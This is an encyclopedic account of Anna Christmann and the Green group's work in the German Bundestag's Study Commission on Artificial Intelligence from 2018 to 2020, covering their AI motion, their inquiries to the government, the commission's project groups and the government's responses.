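# Anna Christmann and the Greens in the Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

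## The commission and Christmann's place in it

Anna Christmann is a German politician of Alliance 90/The Greens who was a member of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2017 to 2025. From 2018 to 2020 she sat on its Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in which 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts examined what artificial intelligence (AI) means for society, research, the economy and the state. A coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) governed at the time. The Greens were in opposition, as were the liberal FDP, The Left and the right-wing AfD.

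Christmann signed most of her written work on AI in those years jointly with others. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Christmann, Janecek et al., 2018), the November motion that laid out the Greens' AI policy, was signed by 23 members of the group. Her speech in the debate that created the commission is her own, and it already contains her main complaint about how the commission would work.

### Why the Bundestag wanted a commission

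A study commission (Enquete-Kommission, from the French word for an inquiry) examines a subject and gives advice on it, as the Bundestag (2018) explained in a plain-language leaflet. It passes no laws and belongs to parliament alone. In a panel discussion transcribed in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), the computer scientist Constanze Kurz distinguished it from the Data Ethics Commission and the Digital Council, which were advising on related questions but belonged to the government.

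Several speakers recognized that the commission's advice could be ignored. In the plenary record of the Bundestag (2018), the independent member Mario Mieruch recalled an earlier study commission on the internet and digital society. He said that five years after it ended, its experts still complained that almost none of their proposals had led to political decisions. Petra Sitte of The Left hoped that this time the results would not disappear into drawers.

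In May 2018 the two governing groups agreed to propose a commission. Their paper is on the website of the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the Bavarian part of the CDU/CSU group. Much of their reasoning was about competition. They said Germany had strong companies and clever people, and should now take the lead in AI innovation. Their title for the commission mentioned social responsibility and economic potential. By the time the motion reached the floor in June, the FDP and The Left had joined as sponsors and the title had grown to cover "economic, social and ecological potential".

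The Greens did not sponsor the motion, but they voted for it. Christmann told the plenary that talks between the groups had produced a truly comprehensive mandate, and her colleague Dieter Janecek thanked the other groups for taking up Green ideas. It is hard to say how much of the longer title came from the Greens. The SPD and The Left had their own reasons to want the word "social" in it, but the ecological part is consistent with Janecek's thanks.

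Martin Hebner of the AfD thought it was too late for a commission, and interrupted several times to say that industry was already using AI and that parliament had nothing left to define. Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU replied that the role of politics was to set the conditions under which companies use the technology, not to tell them how to organise their work. Sören Bartol of the SPD addressed why parliament needed a commission when the government would present the outline of its own AI Strategy three weeks later. He said that the whole of society had to debate a technology this disruptive.

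### Two dates and a mandate

The Bundestag decided to establish the commission on Thursday 28 June 2018. The debate took place that day, and the vote followed it, according to Das Parlament's *Wenn Maschinen denken*, an article in the Bundestag's own weekly. The Bundestag's English summary of the final report (2020) dates the decision to 26 June, but that is almost certainly the day the four groups proposed the commission. Their motion is numbered 19/2978, and the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), a twin motion on vocational training from the same groups, is numbered 19/2979 and dated 26 June.

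A third date, 27 September, comes from the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's press release *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). Its headline refers to the Bundestag setting up the commission, but the release is about the first sitting.

The commission had about two years to reach a common understanding of the technology, investigate its present and future effects on different areas of society, and draw up recommendations for lawmakers. The final report was due after the summer recess of 2020, and the plenary then had to debate it under rule 56 of the rules of procedure, according to a government answer printed by the Bundestag.

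Christmann praised the mandate for covering social and ecological opportunities and risks as well as economic ones, and for placing the work in a European context. She said Germany should help develop a European way that keeps basic rights and social justice in view, rather than compete "blindly" with China and the United States.

### The dispute over public sittings

Christmann thought the mandate gave the public too little access. The Greens had tabled an amendment (19/3016) to open every sitting to the public, but the CDU/CSU and SPD voted it down.

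She argued that newspapers printed wild speculation about AI every day and that people often did not know what to expect from it. People would accept a new technology only if they trusted it, she said, and without acceptance nobody would get far in using it. Trust required a debate across society, so she considered it wrong to let the commission meet behind closed doors. She added that business wanted such a debate too, and cited a nine-point plan that the German AI association had published that week. Janecek pointed to France, where the mathematician Cédric Villani had prepared the national strategy with more than 200 local events.

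Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist and one of the commission's experts, made the best case for the other side, though he often agreed with the Greens. On the panel in FIfF-Kommunikation the day after the first sitting, he said he had no objection to regular public sittings. But he argued that politicians sometimes have to reveal their intentions, and that scientists sometimes have to say something without their employer watching on television.

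These two positions are less far apart than they sound. Christmann's reasons apply most strongly to the evidence that the commission heard, Burchardt's to the moment when members are still making up their minds. The commission ended up dividing its sittings along much the same line:

- The first sitting was public, and parliamentary television broadcast it.
- On 10 February 2020 the public could follow about two hours of expert talks and discussion on bias and risk classes, according to the Bundestag's *Die 18. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020).
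- Reports from the project groups were closed items in the Bundestag's *Die 9. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), the agenda for 1 April 2019.
- A two-day retreat in November 2019 was closed from start to finish, as the Bundestag's *Die 15. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) makes clear.

The commission put the experts' presentations online and published summaries after each phase of project work. Christmann had asked for online participation or dialogue forums, to make up for what she called a missed opportunity in the mandate. A digital platform for citizens followed only in spring 2020, a few months before the report was due. On 28 September 2020 the commission presented its findings in a livestream and took questions from viewers.

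At the end of her speech, she also worried that the government might use the commission as an excuse to delay what it had already announced. She said she had seen neither a plan nor a budget for the promised Franco-German AI centre. Tankred Schipanski of the CDU/CSU assured her that work on all the coalition's AI projects would continue in parallel.

### How 38 people wrote one report

The parliamentary groups chose the experts. The SPD group, for example, announced before the first sitting that it was sending a robotics researcher, a trade unionist, a lawyer and the head of a digital policy network. Once appointed, the experts were formally independent. Burchardt, whom the FDP had proposed, belonged to no party and said he answered only to himself.

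Spokespeople (Obleute), one from each parliamentary group, set the rough direction before the full commission met. Six project groups did most of the detailed work, in two phases. The groups on business, government and health went first, and their work led to the interim recommendations that the Greens questioned the government about in March 2020. Three more groups followed, one on work, education and research, one on mobility and one on media. Each of the six parliamentary groups chaired one project group. Members then covered the themes that had come up in every group, such as data, law and ethics, in the general report.

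In a digest of the final report, Schröder and Röspel (2020), who had both sat on the commission, count 94 meetings of the full commission and its project groups. In the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the project group on work, to which Christmann belonged, said its project phase was too short for such a central subject. The group had only been able to begin discussing the future of social security, and suggested that another body take up the question.

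The Covid-19 pandemic also affected the second phase. The project groups moved mainly to video conferences and digital platforms, and the full commission met online or in hybrid form. Members had to cancel their planned focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland. They also added a chapter on AI and the virus to the general report.

### Dissenting opinions and replies

The commission's 38 members came from six political camps and were never likely to agree on every sentence. A member who could not accept a passage or chapter could write a dissenting opinion (Sondervotum), alone or with others. The signatories stated which part of the text they rejected, and the Bundestag printed their opinion with the report. Members who disagreed with the dissent could answer it in a signed reply (Replik), printed in the same volume. Neither changed the joint text. Schröder and Röspel count 71 dissenting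 opinions and six replies alongside the commission's common positions.

None of these dissents was a vote against the whole report. For example, a footnote to the data chapter of the Bundestag summary records a dissent by the CDU/CSU, the largest group on the commission and half of the coalition that had wanted it. The dissent covers only that chapter of the summary and the recommendations in the general report's chapter on law. Eight members of parliament and six experts signed it.

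Tina Klüwer, one of the CDU/CSU's seven experts on the commission, is not among the fourteen signatories of the group's dissent. A dissent under a parliamentary group's name, including the Greens', therefore may not represent the views of all its members and experts, but the list of signatories shows who supported it.

### Christmann and the Green delegation

Christmann came to the commission as a political scientist with some experience of research administration. According to the CV in her application for a place on the Greens' state list (Christmann 2024), she studied political science, mathematics and economics in Heidelberg and took a doctorate in political science in Switzerland in 2011. She then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at a centre for democracy studies in Zurich. From 2013 to 2017 she was an official in the science ministry of Baden-Württemberg. In the Bundestag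 she sat on the committee on education and research and, until 2021, the committee on digital affairs. Later she was the federal government's coordinator for aerospace and its commissioner for start-ups and the digital economy, and in 2023 and 2024 she sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

Six people represented the Greens in the project groups. Four were members of parliament: Christmann, Janecek, Tabea Rößner and Danyal Bayaz. The other two were the experts Hannah Bast and Stefan Heumann. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), the official list as of 12 June 2020, has them in these places:

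| Project group | Full member | Deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Danyal Bayaz | Dieter Janecek |
| Government | Tabea Rößner | Stefan Heumann |
| Health | Anna Christmann (chair) | Hannah Bast |
| Work, education and research | Anna Christmann | Danyal Bayaz |
| Mobility | Dieter Janecek | Hannah Bast |
| Media | Tabea Rößner | Stefan Heumann |

"Full member" and "deputy" here refer only to the project groups. The list does not show who held a full seat on the commission itself. It includes seven experts for the CDU/CSU, four for the SPD and two for each of the other groups, 19 in all. If the 19 parliamentary seats were divided the same way, as seems likely, the Greens had two full seats for their four members of parliament.

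The Greens were no better represented in the project groups. Christmann was the only Green among the 13 full members in each of her two groups. As chair of the health group, she could influence how it worked, but she was still only one of 13 members deciding what it recommended.

Heumann, a board member of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, gave the commission an overview of other countries' AI strategies. In the presentation, *Nationale KI-Strategien in EU und USA*, Heumann reported that governments rather than parliaments usually drove national strategies, that France had consulted citizens as well as experts, that parliament had played a prominent part in Britain, and that the United States still had no national strategy. The presentation closed with questions for the commission, including how to deal with the lead that governments had taken and how to balance public debate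 against substantive work.

Christmann appears to have led the Green delegation in practice. She spoke first for the Greens in the founding debate, was the first signatory of their motion, and chaired the only project group assigned to them. *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), the Bundestag's programme for the public presentation in September 2020, lists her as giving the Green group's closing summary. She shared the podium with René Röspel, whom the digest of the report describes as the SPD's Obmann, its spokesperson on the commission. It is therefore plausible that Christmann held the same office for the Greens, but neither the programme nor the membership list gives her the title. It is fair to describe her as the leading Green voice on the commission, but calling her "Obfrau" would require a better source.

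## The Green motion of November 2018

A motion (Antrag) is a proposal that the Bundestag adopt a set of findings and address demands to the government. The Greens' motion on AI, with Christmann as first signatory, is dated 6 November 2018, less than six weeks after the study commission first met. It is eight pages long and has seven groups of demands.

The government published its AI Strategy on 15 November, nine days later, so the Greens were criticising only the key points it had released in July. In their view, these named some important goals but not the instruments or budget for reaching them. FIfF (2018), an association of computer professionals, had also noted that nobody could tell how much the government would spend. It had complained that the key points did not define AI, but the Greens did not define it either.

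### The argument for a European path

The Greens began by arguing that only those who understand AI and are willing to invest in technological leadership can shape it according to their own social, legal and ethical rules. They called this ability sovereignty. Everyone else, they argued, would depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

The Greens also argued that Germany could not achieve this alone. Without determined European investment, they expected East Asia and Silicon Valley to keep setting the terms for AI. They objected to both models, because they saw AI leading to far-reaching surveillance in China and expected it to give more power to already dominant digital companies in the United States. They therefore wanted Europe to pool its national efforts and take its own path, which the motion contrasts with a "blind race" against the two. Christmann had used nearly the same words in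 the June debate on the commission, so this part of the jointly signed text probably reflects her own thinking.

The Greens offered little evidence that latecomers lose the ability to set rules. They pointed out that China, France, Canada and the United States had all presented AI strategies in the previous eighteen months, some with billions in funding, while Germany was still waiting for one. That shows only that Germany was late. The Greens also assumed that whoever develops a technology decides which values it serves, and that European governments would agree on those values and share the cost. They did not estimate how far behind Europe was or what catching up would cost.

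It is also a little odd that the Greens rejected a race while warning that Germany was falling behind in it. They probably objected to racing alone and without regard for basic rights, rather than to competing at all.

### The argument that law enables innovation

The Greens wrote that a consistent legal framework was a precondition for the lasting use of AI, not a brake on it. Alongside this claim, they cited only the European Commission's AI plan of April 2018, in which they said the Commission had recognised this, and a European Parliament resolution on AI from early 2017. These citations show that others agreed with them, but readers have to infer the Greens' reasoning from their demands.

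Part of the motion is about data. AI developers need a lot of it, and much of the useful data is personal. The Greens denied that protecting personal data conflicts with innovation. They proposed different forms of access depending on how personal the data is and how much legal risk it carries. Researchers and companies would then know what they may use.

The rest of the motion is about trust, which Christmann had already used to argue for public sittings. People have less reason to reject the technology if they can find out how a system reached a decision about them and can challenge it.

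The Greens' argument assumes that clear rules help developers more than complying with them hinders them. The Greens gave no example of a company that legal uncertainty had held back. Daniela Kluckert of the FDP later gave examples for both sides in the Bundestag debate of 15 February 2019, recorded in *Plenarprotokoll 19/81* (2019). She said that German firms with AI for early cancer detection had to wait two years for an official assessment, and would be insolvent or abroad by then. In that case, the law does slow developers down. But Kluckert also complained that nobody had settled the line between public and non-public data. This is the kind of uncertainty the Greens wanted to remove, so their argument is stronger where rules are unclear than where procedures are slow.

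The Green group has kept to this line. *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025), a motion that Christmann did not sign, praised the EU's AI Act as a pioneering legal framework and called for faster implementation along with support for innovation.

### What the Greens demanded

The motion contains only two specific sums. The government had planned 500,000 euros for a Franco-German AI research network. The Greens wanted 100 million euros in 2019 alone for independent AI institutes with links across Europe. They took the idea from ELLIS and CLAIRE, two initiatives started by researchers. The institutes would be non-profit organisations, like the Vector Institute in Canada or the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in Heidelberg, and could spend the money on higher salaries or computing power. Sites would compete to host them on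 scientific criteria.

The Greens also wanted universities and research institutes to have more freedom over pay under the Academic Freedom Act (Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz). They asked for a joint European doctoral programme, money towards a European undertaking for high-performance computing, and permanent programmes to bring women into the field, including outreach in schools and a competition among universities for the best courses for women.

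The Greens wanted small and medium-sized companies to benefit most from the tax relief for research that the government had announced, and AI start-ups to get easier access to venture capital. They wanted the planned federal agency for breakthrough innovations to become more European and focus on sustainable development. They proposed one new institution, a non-profit foundation called INSDA, for social and ecological applications unlikely to be profitable enough for ordinary investors. They also called for a national "Green IT" strategy to limit the energy and materials that AI uses.

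Much of the economic programme depends on data. The Greens wanted to require public authorities to publish traffic, weather and environmental data, land register entries and court rulings, free of charge and in machine-readable form. They asked the government to examine how patients could voluntarily donate health data to public research, and how anonymised or artificially generated data could help developers.

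**Regulation.** The strictness of the rules was to depend on what a system does to people. Learning algorithms that decide about citizens would have to meet high standards, especially in public services, education, health care and credit scoring. For less sensitive uses, a check when someone suspects a problem could be enough. The Greens did not speak of risk classes, but this is an early and simple version of the idea that the commission later argued about. The main legal changes were:

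- a statutory duty to make such decisions traceable and to disclose the data behind them;
- ways for people to challenge automated decisions in court or before specialised arbitration bodies, and a wider right for consumer associations to sue;
- rules on liability for self-driving cars and protection against faulty automated credit decisions;
- a legal framework for AI on platforms that influence public opinion, for example a duty to label it;
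- a more specific version of data protection law for AI, in Germany and the EU;
- where necessary, narrow and clearly defined powers for security authorities that use facial recognition, passenger data or predictive policing.

Under the motion, works councils and the federal anti-discrimination agency would get more resources to check for discrimination, and the government would create new independent bodies where these were not enough. The Greens also thought that automated decisions could discriminate less than human ones, and wanted public authorities to have special spaces for trying out useful systems sooner.

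The Greens called on the government to involve civil society beyond its online consultation and to set measurable indicators of success for the Strategy. They also wanted it to take up the study commission's interim results as they came out and carry out the recommendations before the end of the legislative term. They called for a dialogue under the United Nations and an AI summit like the climate conferences, where governments could agree on standards against social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour.

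### The inquiry into the Strategy

After the Strategy came out, Janecek and Christmann led a minor inquiry (Kleine Anfrage) with 72 written questions about it. They accepted that it described many of the challenges correctly, but thought it lacked priorities, target dates and indicators. They could not tell where the announced 3 billion euros would go, and they were disappointed that the government had no ambitious joint plans with France.

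The federal government replied in February (Bundesregierung, 2019), and its answer largely confirmed the complaint about money. The 2019 budget contained an extra 50 million euros for AI, but the ministries could not yet spend it because they had not agreed on an overall plan. The government also could not yet divide the 3 billion euros between years, or between new and existing measures.

The government rejected several Green ideas outright. It argued that a central foundation was the wrong instrument for such a varied task, and that setting priorities among applications would close off options in a fast-moving field. ELLIS had proposed spending 100 million euros a year, but the government replied that the proposal had not been addressed to Germany and that EU members had not yet discussed it.

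The Greens said the Strategy did not mention the energy that AI consumes. The government said that it did, and pointed to its plan for 50 flagship environmental applications, but admitted that it had no concrete measures planned for reducing AI's own consumption. A study for the economy ministry assumed that the electricity use of data centres would rise from 14 to 17 terawatt hours by 2030, and the government did not know how much of this was due to AI. In the February debate Janecek cited a scenario from the French strategy in which digital technology would use up to ten times as much electricity by 2030. The two figures are hard to compare because neither is for AI alone.

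The government acknowledged the risk of discrimination when asked about it, and referred to European data protection law, which in principle gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by machines alone. It was still examining whether Germany needed new laws and was waiting for the Data Ethics Commission. It had also not decided whether to use facial recognition in public places after the trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station.

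### Objections and votes

Christmann opened the first plenary debate on the motion on 30 November 2018, according to the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/69* (2018). Ten committees considered the motion on 12 December. The lead committee's report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019), attributes statements to parliamentary groups rather than individuals, so the Green replies should not be quoted as Christmann's, although she was the Greens' rapporteur.

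The CDU/CSU wanted Germany to build its own network before moving on to Europe. It warned that regulating too early would restrict academic freedom, and preferred to let the study commission establish the facts. The Greens saw no conflict between the commission's work and acting on urgent decisions now. They said the commission could spend two years on the social debate, but other countries were not waiting and some decisions were already urgent. They also answered that existing European law left plenty of room for better and safer access to data.

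The SPD liked the focus on European values, but thought the Greens should have waited for the Strategy before writing their motion. It also criticized the motion for not mentioning further training. This criticism is fair, because the Greens wanted changes in working life to be anticipated and researched, but none of their demands deals with retraining workers. The SPD also doubted that the EMBL was a good model for a policy meant to build companies, since the EMBL does basic research.

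The sharpest exchange was over how much money was available for 2019. The Greens had said only 50 million euros, and the SPD corrected this to 142.2 million. The Greens replied that the rest came from ministry budgets that had hardly grown. Both figures are right, but the Greens' figure better measures what the Strategy had added.

The FDP agreed with much of the motion, including the passages on open data and salaries, but thought it gave the state too large a role. The AfD called parts of it ideological and feared that Germany would lose know-how through European cooperation. The Left supported the motion for its focus on sustainability and the common good.

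| Committee | For the motion | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (lead), foreign affairs, economy, family, transport, digital affairs | Greens, Left | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD | FDP |
| Interior | Greens | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD, Left | FDP |
| Defence | Greens | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD | FDP, Left |
| Environment | Greens, Left | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD, FDP | none |
| European affairs | Greens, Left | CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP | AfD |

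The lead committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. Both governing groups opposed it, so it had no realistic chance of passing when it returned to the plenary on 15 February 2019.

### Christmann's speech in February 2019

Christmann used her speech that day mainly to argue for a European approach to AI. She recalled that researchers had invented the web at CERN, the European physics laboratory, but that few of its applications had come from Europe. She saw a second chance in AI because it still depended on basic research, where she considered Europe strong. According to the Bundestag record, she called it a mistake to aim for "AI made in Germany" instead of "AI made in Europe", and accused the government of losing itself in tiny activities, "20 AI trainers here and 12 centres there". She said that people who share European values should develop the technology, because development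 by autocracies would lead to social scoring.

She also drew on the government's answer to the inquiry. She said the government had put 3 billion euros "in the shop window" and did not even know what to do with this year's 50 million. When the Greens asked how it would bring more women into AI, it mainly mentioned Girls' Day, an annual careers event. Christmann said she liked Girls' Day but did not think it could be the whole answer.

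Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU replied that the European link already existed because the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence was taking the lead in CLAIRE. Christmann had complained that the government was not supporting these networks, not that Germany was absent from them, and she called out to ask whether Schön was listening at all.

### Human control

In the motion and their 72 questions, the Greens were concerned with systems already in use or close to it, such as credit scoring, facial recognition, news feeds and self-driving cars. They did not discuss highly capable AI escaping human control in either document. They raised human control only in connection with weapons. They wanted an international ban, under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, on lethal systems that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". Their worry was that states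 would choose to hand over the decision to kill.

Other speakers in the February debate came closer to the subject. Marc Jongen of the AfD asked whether people would remain the highest authority over the growing power of algorithms or lose control of the process. Petra Sitte of The Left thought it more useful to call AI machine learning, or even automated statistics, and contrasted this with futuristic ideas of "strong AI" replacing humans. Christmann spoke after both and did not take up the question.

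## The inquiry of March 2020 into the interim recommendations

By the end of 2019, three of the commission's six project groups had agreed on recommendations. On 3 March 2020, Christmann, Gehring and colleagues asked the government in 30 written questions what it had done with the recommendations. Seventeen Green members of parliament, including all four who worked on the commission, signed this minor inquiry, *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (Drucksache 19/18234).

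### What the project groups published

The groups on business, government and health had met from February to September 2019. Their summaries are dated 18 December, which the Greens also give as the publication date. But the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's press release *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019), dated 19 December, says the commission published them "today".

The three groups' full reports stayed unpublished. In the plenary debate of 20 December, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2019), Anke Domscheit-Berg of The Left complained that the commission had rejected her group's requests to release them. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD, who chaired the commission, replied that it had originally decided to publish nothing.

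Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU chaired the business group. According to the summary on the Bundestag's website, the group thought the government's 3 billion euros up to 2025 compared well within Europe but poorly with the rest of the world. It wanted measurable indicators for the AI Strategy, as the Greens had in 2018, and a central body for AI with the authority to give instructions.

The group also saw great potential in a "Sustainable AI" brand, provided that concrete requirements for it could be defined and enforced. It discussed data trustees as a possibility but did not recommend them outright. These are independent bodies that manage access to data on behalf of the people or companies it comes from.

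Two footnotes record disagreement. The majority wanted the state to invest considerably more in AI, especially in start-ups, applied research and infrastructure. A minority, which the footnote does not name, thought that only AI that serves the common good deserved public funding. Jessica Tatti, the full member for The Left, told the plenary that her party had rejected the business report, and called for public investment in projects for the common good such as smart power grids and wheelchairs that find barrier-free routes. She may well have belonged to the minority, but she did not say so. There is no evidence that the Greens belonged to it either, and their 2018 motion had asked for easier access to venture capital for AI start-ups in general.

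The other footnote does name the Greens. The summary lists the rules on personal data among the obstacles to AI in Europe, and the SPD and the Greens declared that they did not share this view. They had taken the same position in their motion.

The group on government wanted public authorities to check the risk class of the AI systems they use and to meet the transparency requirements for that class. It also wanted the state to ensure that its systems do not discriminate in actual use, including when an official decides with a machine's help. This is stricter than testing the software alone, because officials may follow its advice in some cases and ignore it in others.

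This group had the hardest time agreeing. Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU said the deepest conflict was over security. Domscheit-Berg, who had chaired the group, called the result a position paper of the governing coalition. She wanted risk classes to lead to bans where necessary, for example on facial recognition in public places. Tabea Rößner, the Green full member, complained that dozens of amendments had arrived shortly before the deadline, and would have liked a clearer commitment to outlawing lethal autonomous weapons.

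### The recommendations of Christmann's group

The health group made ten recommendations, which are summarized on the Bundestag's website. In the first, it asked the government to produce a strategy for AI in health care within a year, with concrete steps and funding for the next five years. Much of the rest depended on better computer systems in hospitals. The group cited an estimate by the association of German university hospitals that each clinic was underinvesting in IT by 5 to 10 million euros a year.

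The group's proposal on data went further than the Green motion, which had only asked the government to examine voluntary donations of health data. It would work roughly like this:

1. Patients decide whether to release their data for research. They can limit the release to certain data or uses, and they can withdraw it.
2. Decentralised trust centres remove the patients' names or replace them with codes.
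3. A national register, or a network of registers, stores the data under high security standards and gives researchers access.

The group had taken outside advice before it finished its work. TMF, a German association for medical research, took part in an expert discussion in May 2019 and submitted recommendations in September.

The tenth recommendation was that patients should be able to refuse the use of AI, as long as a refusal did not burden the solidarity-based health system with disproportionate extra costs or put other patients at a disadvantage, now or in the future. If AI one day makes a diagnosis much cheaper, an insurer could use the cost condition to argue that the older method is too expensive to keep offering.

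Mario Brandenburg of the FDP criticised the right to refuse in the December debate. He thought it subtly stoked fear because the text contained no matching right to have AI used. He pointed out that a patient might want a machine's help against a biased human judgement. Kolbe answered that people in care would accept AI only if they were allowed to say no. Brandenburg had a point about the missing right, although the same recommendation calls for all patients to have access to AI applications.

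Christmann did not speak in that debate. Andreas Steier of the CDU/CSU, a member of her group, cited the group as an example of how to work on the subject without ideological preconceptions.

### The argument for acting before the final report

Christmann and colleagues assumed that a study commission has an effect only if the government takes up its recommendations, examines them carefully and carries them out promptly where possible. They thought the government needed to do this continuously, before the final report, because AI was developing quickly and other countries were competing. They feared that developments contrary to the common good would become hard to reverse in the meantime.

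As a warning, they cited the study commission on the internet and digital society, which Mario Mieruch had already brought up in 2018. They thought the government's failure to take up the commission's advice partly explained years of standstill in digital policy. Rößner, who had made the same argument in December, pointed out that the groups had agreed on those recommendations by consensus, and said she was still waiting for public committee meetings and Green IT. She said that if nobody carried out such advice, the whole exercise was just further training for members of parliament.

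The example shows that a government can ignore a final report, but not that earlier action would have helped, because such a government may also ignore an interim report. The electoral calendar is a better argument for acting early. The Greens wrote that it would be "fatal" to leave the subject to the next legislative term. The final report was due in autumn 2020 and an election a year later, so a government that waited for the report would have had little time to legislate.

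Like the Greens, the digital industry association Bitkom (2019) was impatient. On the day of the December debate, it said that implementation had to begin the next day, without waiting for the commission to write down all its ideas. It named the health proposals as a place to start.

The Greens did not discuss the difficulty that the summaries gave the views of majorities, while the dissenting opinions were to follow only with the final report. A government that acted on all the summaries at once would also have acted on the finding that data protection holds back AI, which the Greens rejected.

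### What the Greens asked

The first four questions covered whether the government had read and assessed the recommendations, which it considered urgent, which it was already carrying out and which it rejected. Seven questions on business and four on the state followed, then ten on health, one for each recommendation of Christmann's group. The last five were about coordination, the European Commission, the timetable for the AI Strategy and support for young researchers. Most of the questions on individual recommendations also covered who in the government was responsible, how much money it had set aside and for how long.

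The Greens sometimes made the recommendations sound firmer than they were. They asked about the "Sustainable AI" brand without mentioning that the group had said its value depended on enforceable requirements, and about the right to refuse AI without mentioning the two conditions attached to it. They also attributed several findings to the study commission as a whole, although only a majority in a project group had approved them. They left data protection out of their list of the obstacles that the business group saw to a European data economy.

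### What the government answered

The research ministry sent the reply on 9 April, and the Bundestag printed it five days later as Drucksache 19/18616. The federal government's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) answers questions 1 to 25 jointly and only the last five individually. In the joint answer, the government said it neither bases its actions on preliminary reports nor assesses them in public, because doing so would pre-empt the final report, the Bundestag's debate on it and the revision of the AI Strategy.

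| Subject | What the Greens asked | Answer | Money or date named | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sustainable AI" brand (question 9) | Does the government plan one, and who would pay for it? | No comment on interim results | None | Whether it wanted a brand at all |
| Data trustees (question 11) | What does it think of them, and of making firms with public contracts share non-personal data? | No comment | None | Its view of both ideas |
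| Risk classes for state AI (question 12) | What has it begun or planned so that the state can check its systems? | No comment | None | Whether any authority had started |
| Release of health data (question 18) | Will it allow voluntary, graded and revocable release? | No comment | None | When patients could release data, and who would run the trust centres |
| Women researchers (question 29) | Which programme supports them, how many, for how long and with how much money? | A research ministry funding guideline; selected projects were going through approval | 19 June 2019, the date of the guideline | Number of women, duration and budget |

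The government's reason for waiting is stronger for some recommendations than for others. The full commission was still working on data, law and sustainability, and was evaluating proposals from other bodies such as the Data Ethics Commission. It made sense not to settle on a system of risk classes before that work was finished. The reason is weaker for hospital IT, because nothing in the remaining work was likely to show that clinics needed less investment. The health group had also asked for a strategy within a year, and most of that year would be gone by the time the final report came out.

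This reason also does not explain why the government declined to say whether it had read the recommendations or which ministry was dealing with them. It could have answered both questions without judging any of the advice.

The government's slowness is clearest in its reply on women researchers. The Greens had pressed it on the subject since 2018 and were now asking about a programme it had mentioned in an earlier answer. Almost ten months after the guideline appeared, reviewers had chosen the projects, but these were still awaiting formal approval. The delay may have been normal, since scientific review takes time, but that does not explain the missing budget. Asked about other programmes for young AI researchers and their funding, the government referred to general research funding and said it would decide on additional measures when it revised the Strategy.

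The government said that the ministries for research, economic affairs and labour jointly led the Strategy and that each ministry carried out its own measures. This arrangement was quite far from the central body with authority that the business group had wanted. The government was in contact with the European Commission about AI, but thought that any discussion of the study commission's results should wait for the final report. European plans were already moving ahead, as the European Commission had published its white paper on AI in February.

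### Did existing programmes already cover the advice?

The government answered Question 3 by referring the Greens to the Strategy, its website and four earlier answers to parliament. It could have argued that it was already doing much of what the project groups recommended, but it did not. One of the earlier answers, from September 2019, described measures taken up to July of that year, five months before the summaries came out (Bundesregierung 2019).

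Some material for such a case existed. The business group had asked for places where researchers could test AI under lighter rules, and according to the November progress report of the Bundesregierung (2019), the economy ministry had launched a strategy for such test areas in December 2018. The same report describes AI projects in a large innovation programme for small and medium-sized firms, another of the group's concerns. On health, an answer printed by the Bundestag mentions funding calls planned for autumn 2019 on "smart algorithms and expert systems" in patient care. The health group noted that a recent law on digital care provided a trial phase for health apps, which partly met its request for temporary reimbursement of new technology.

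In December, Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU gave the plenary an answer on data trustees that the government could have given in April. He said the idea was part of Gaia-X, the economy ministry's project for a European cloud infrastructure, and that citizens would be able to grant or withdraw access to their data with a click.

The government had a reasonable case on start-ups, test areas and research funding, but a much weaker one on rights and controls. None of these measures required authorities to check their AI by risk class or allowed patients to refuse the use of AI.

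### The timetable for the AI Strategy

The only future date the government gave was for its revision of the AI Strategy, which it intended to finish in the first half of 2020. It said it was drawing on all available reports and recommendations from relevant bodies. This is hard to reconcile with its refusal to act on interim results, because the commission's final report was not due until after the summer. If the government had kept to its timetable, the interim summaries would have been the only published advice from the commission that it could use.

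The government did not keep to its schedule for revising the Strategy. In a later inquiry, printed with the government's reply, members of the FDP wrote that the revision was now due "this autumn". The revised Strategy of the Bundesregierung (2020) is dated December 2020, about half a year late and a year after the project groups had published their summaries. The Greens' complaint about slowness was therefore justified about the Strategy, although the delay also gave the ministries time to read the final report. The April reply shows that the government was unwilling to discuss its plans for most of the individual recommendations, though it may still have had some.

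## The final report of October 2020 and the Green dissents

In April 2020 the government declined to discuss the commission's advice before the final report. The Bundestag published that report on 28 October as Drucksache 19/23700. It is about 800 pages long and contains the general report, the reports of the six project groups, 71 dissenting opinions and six replies.

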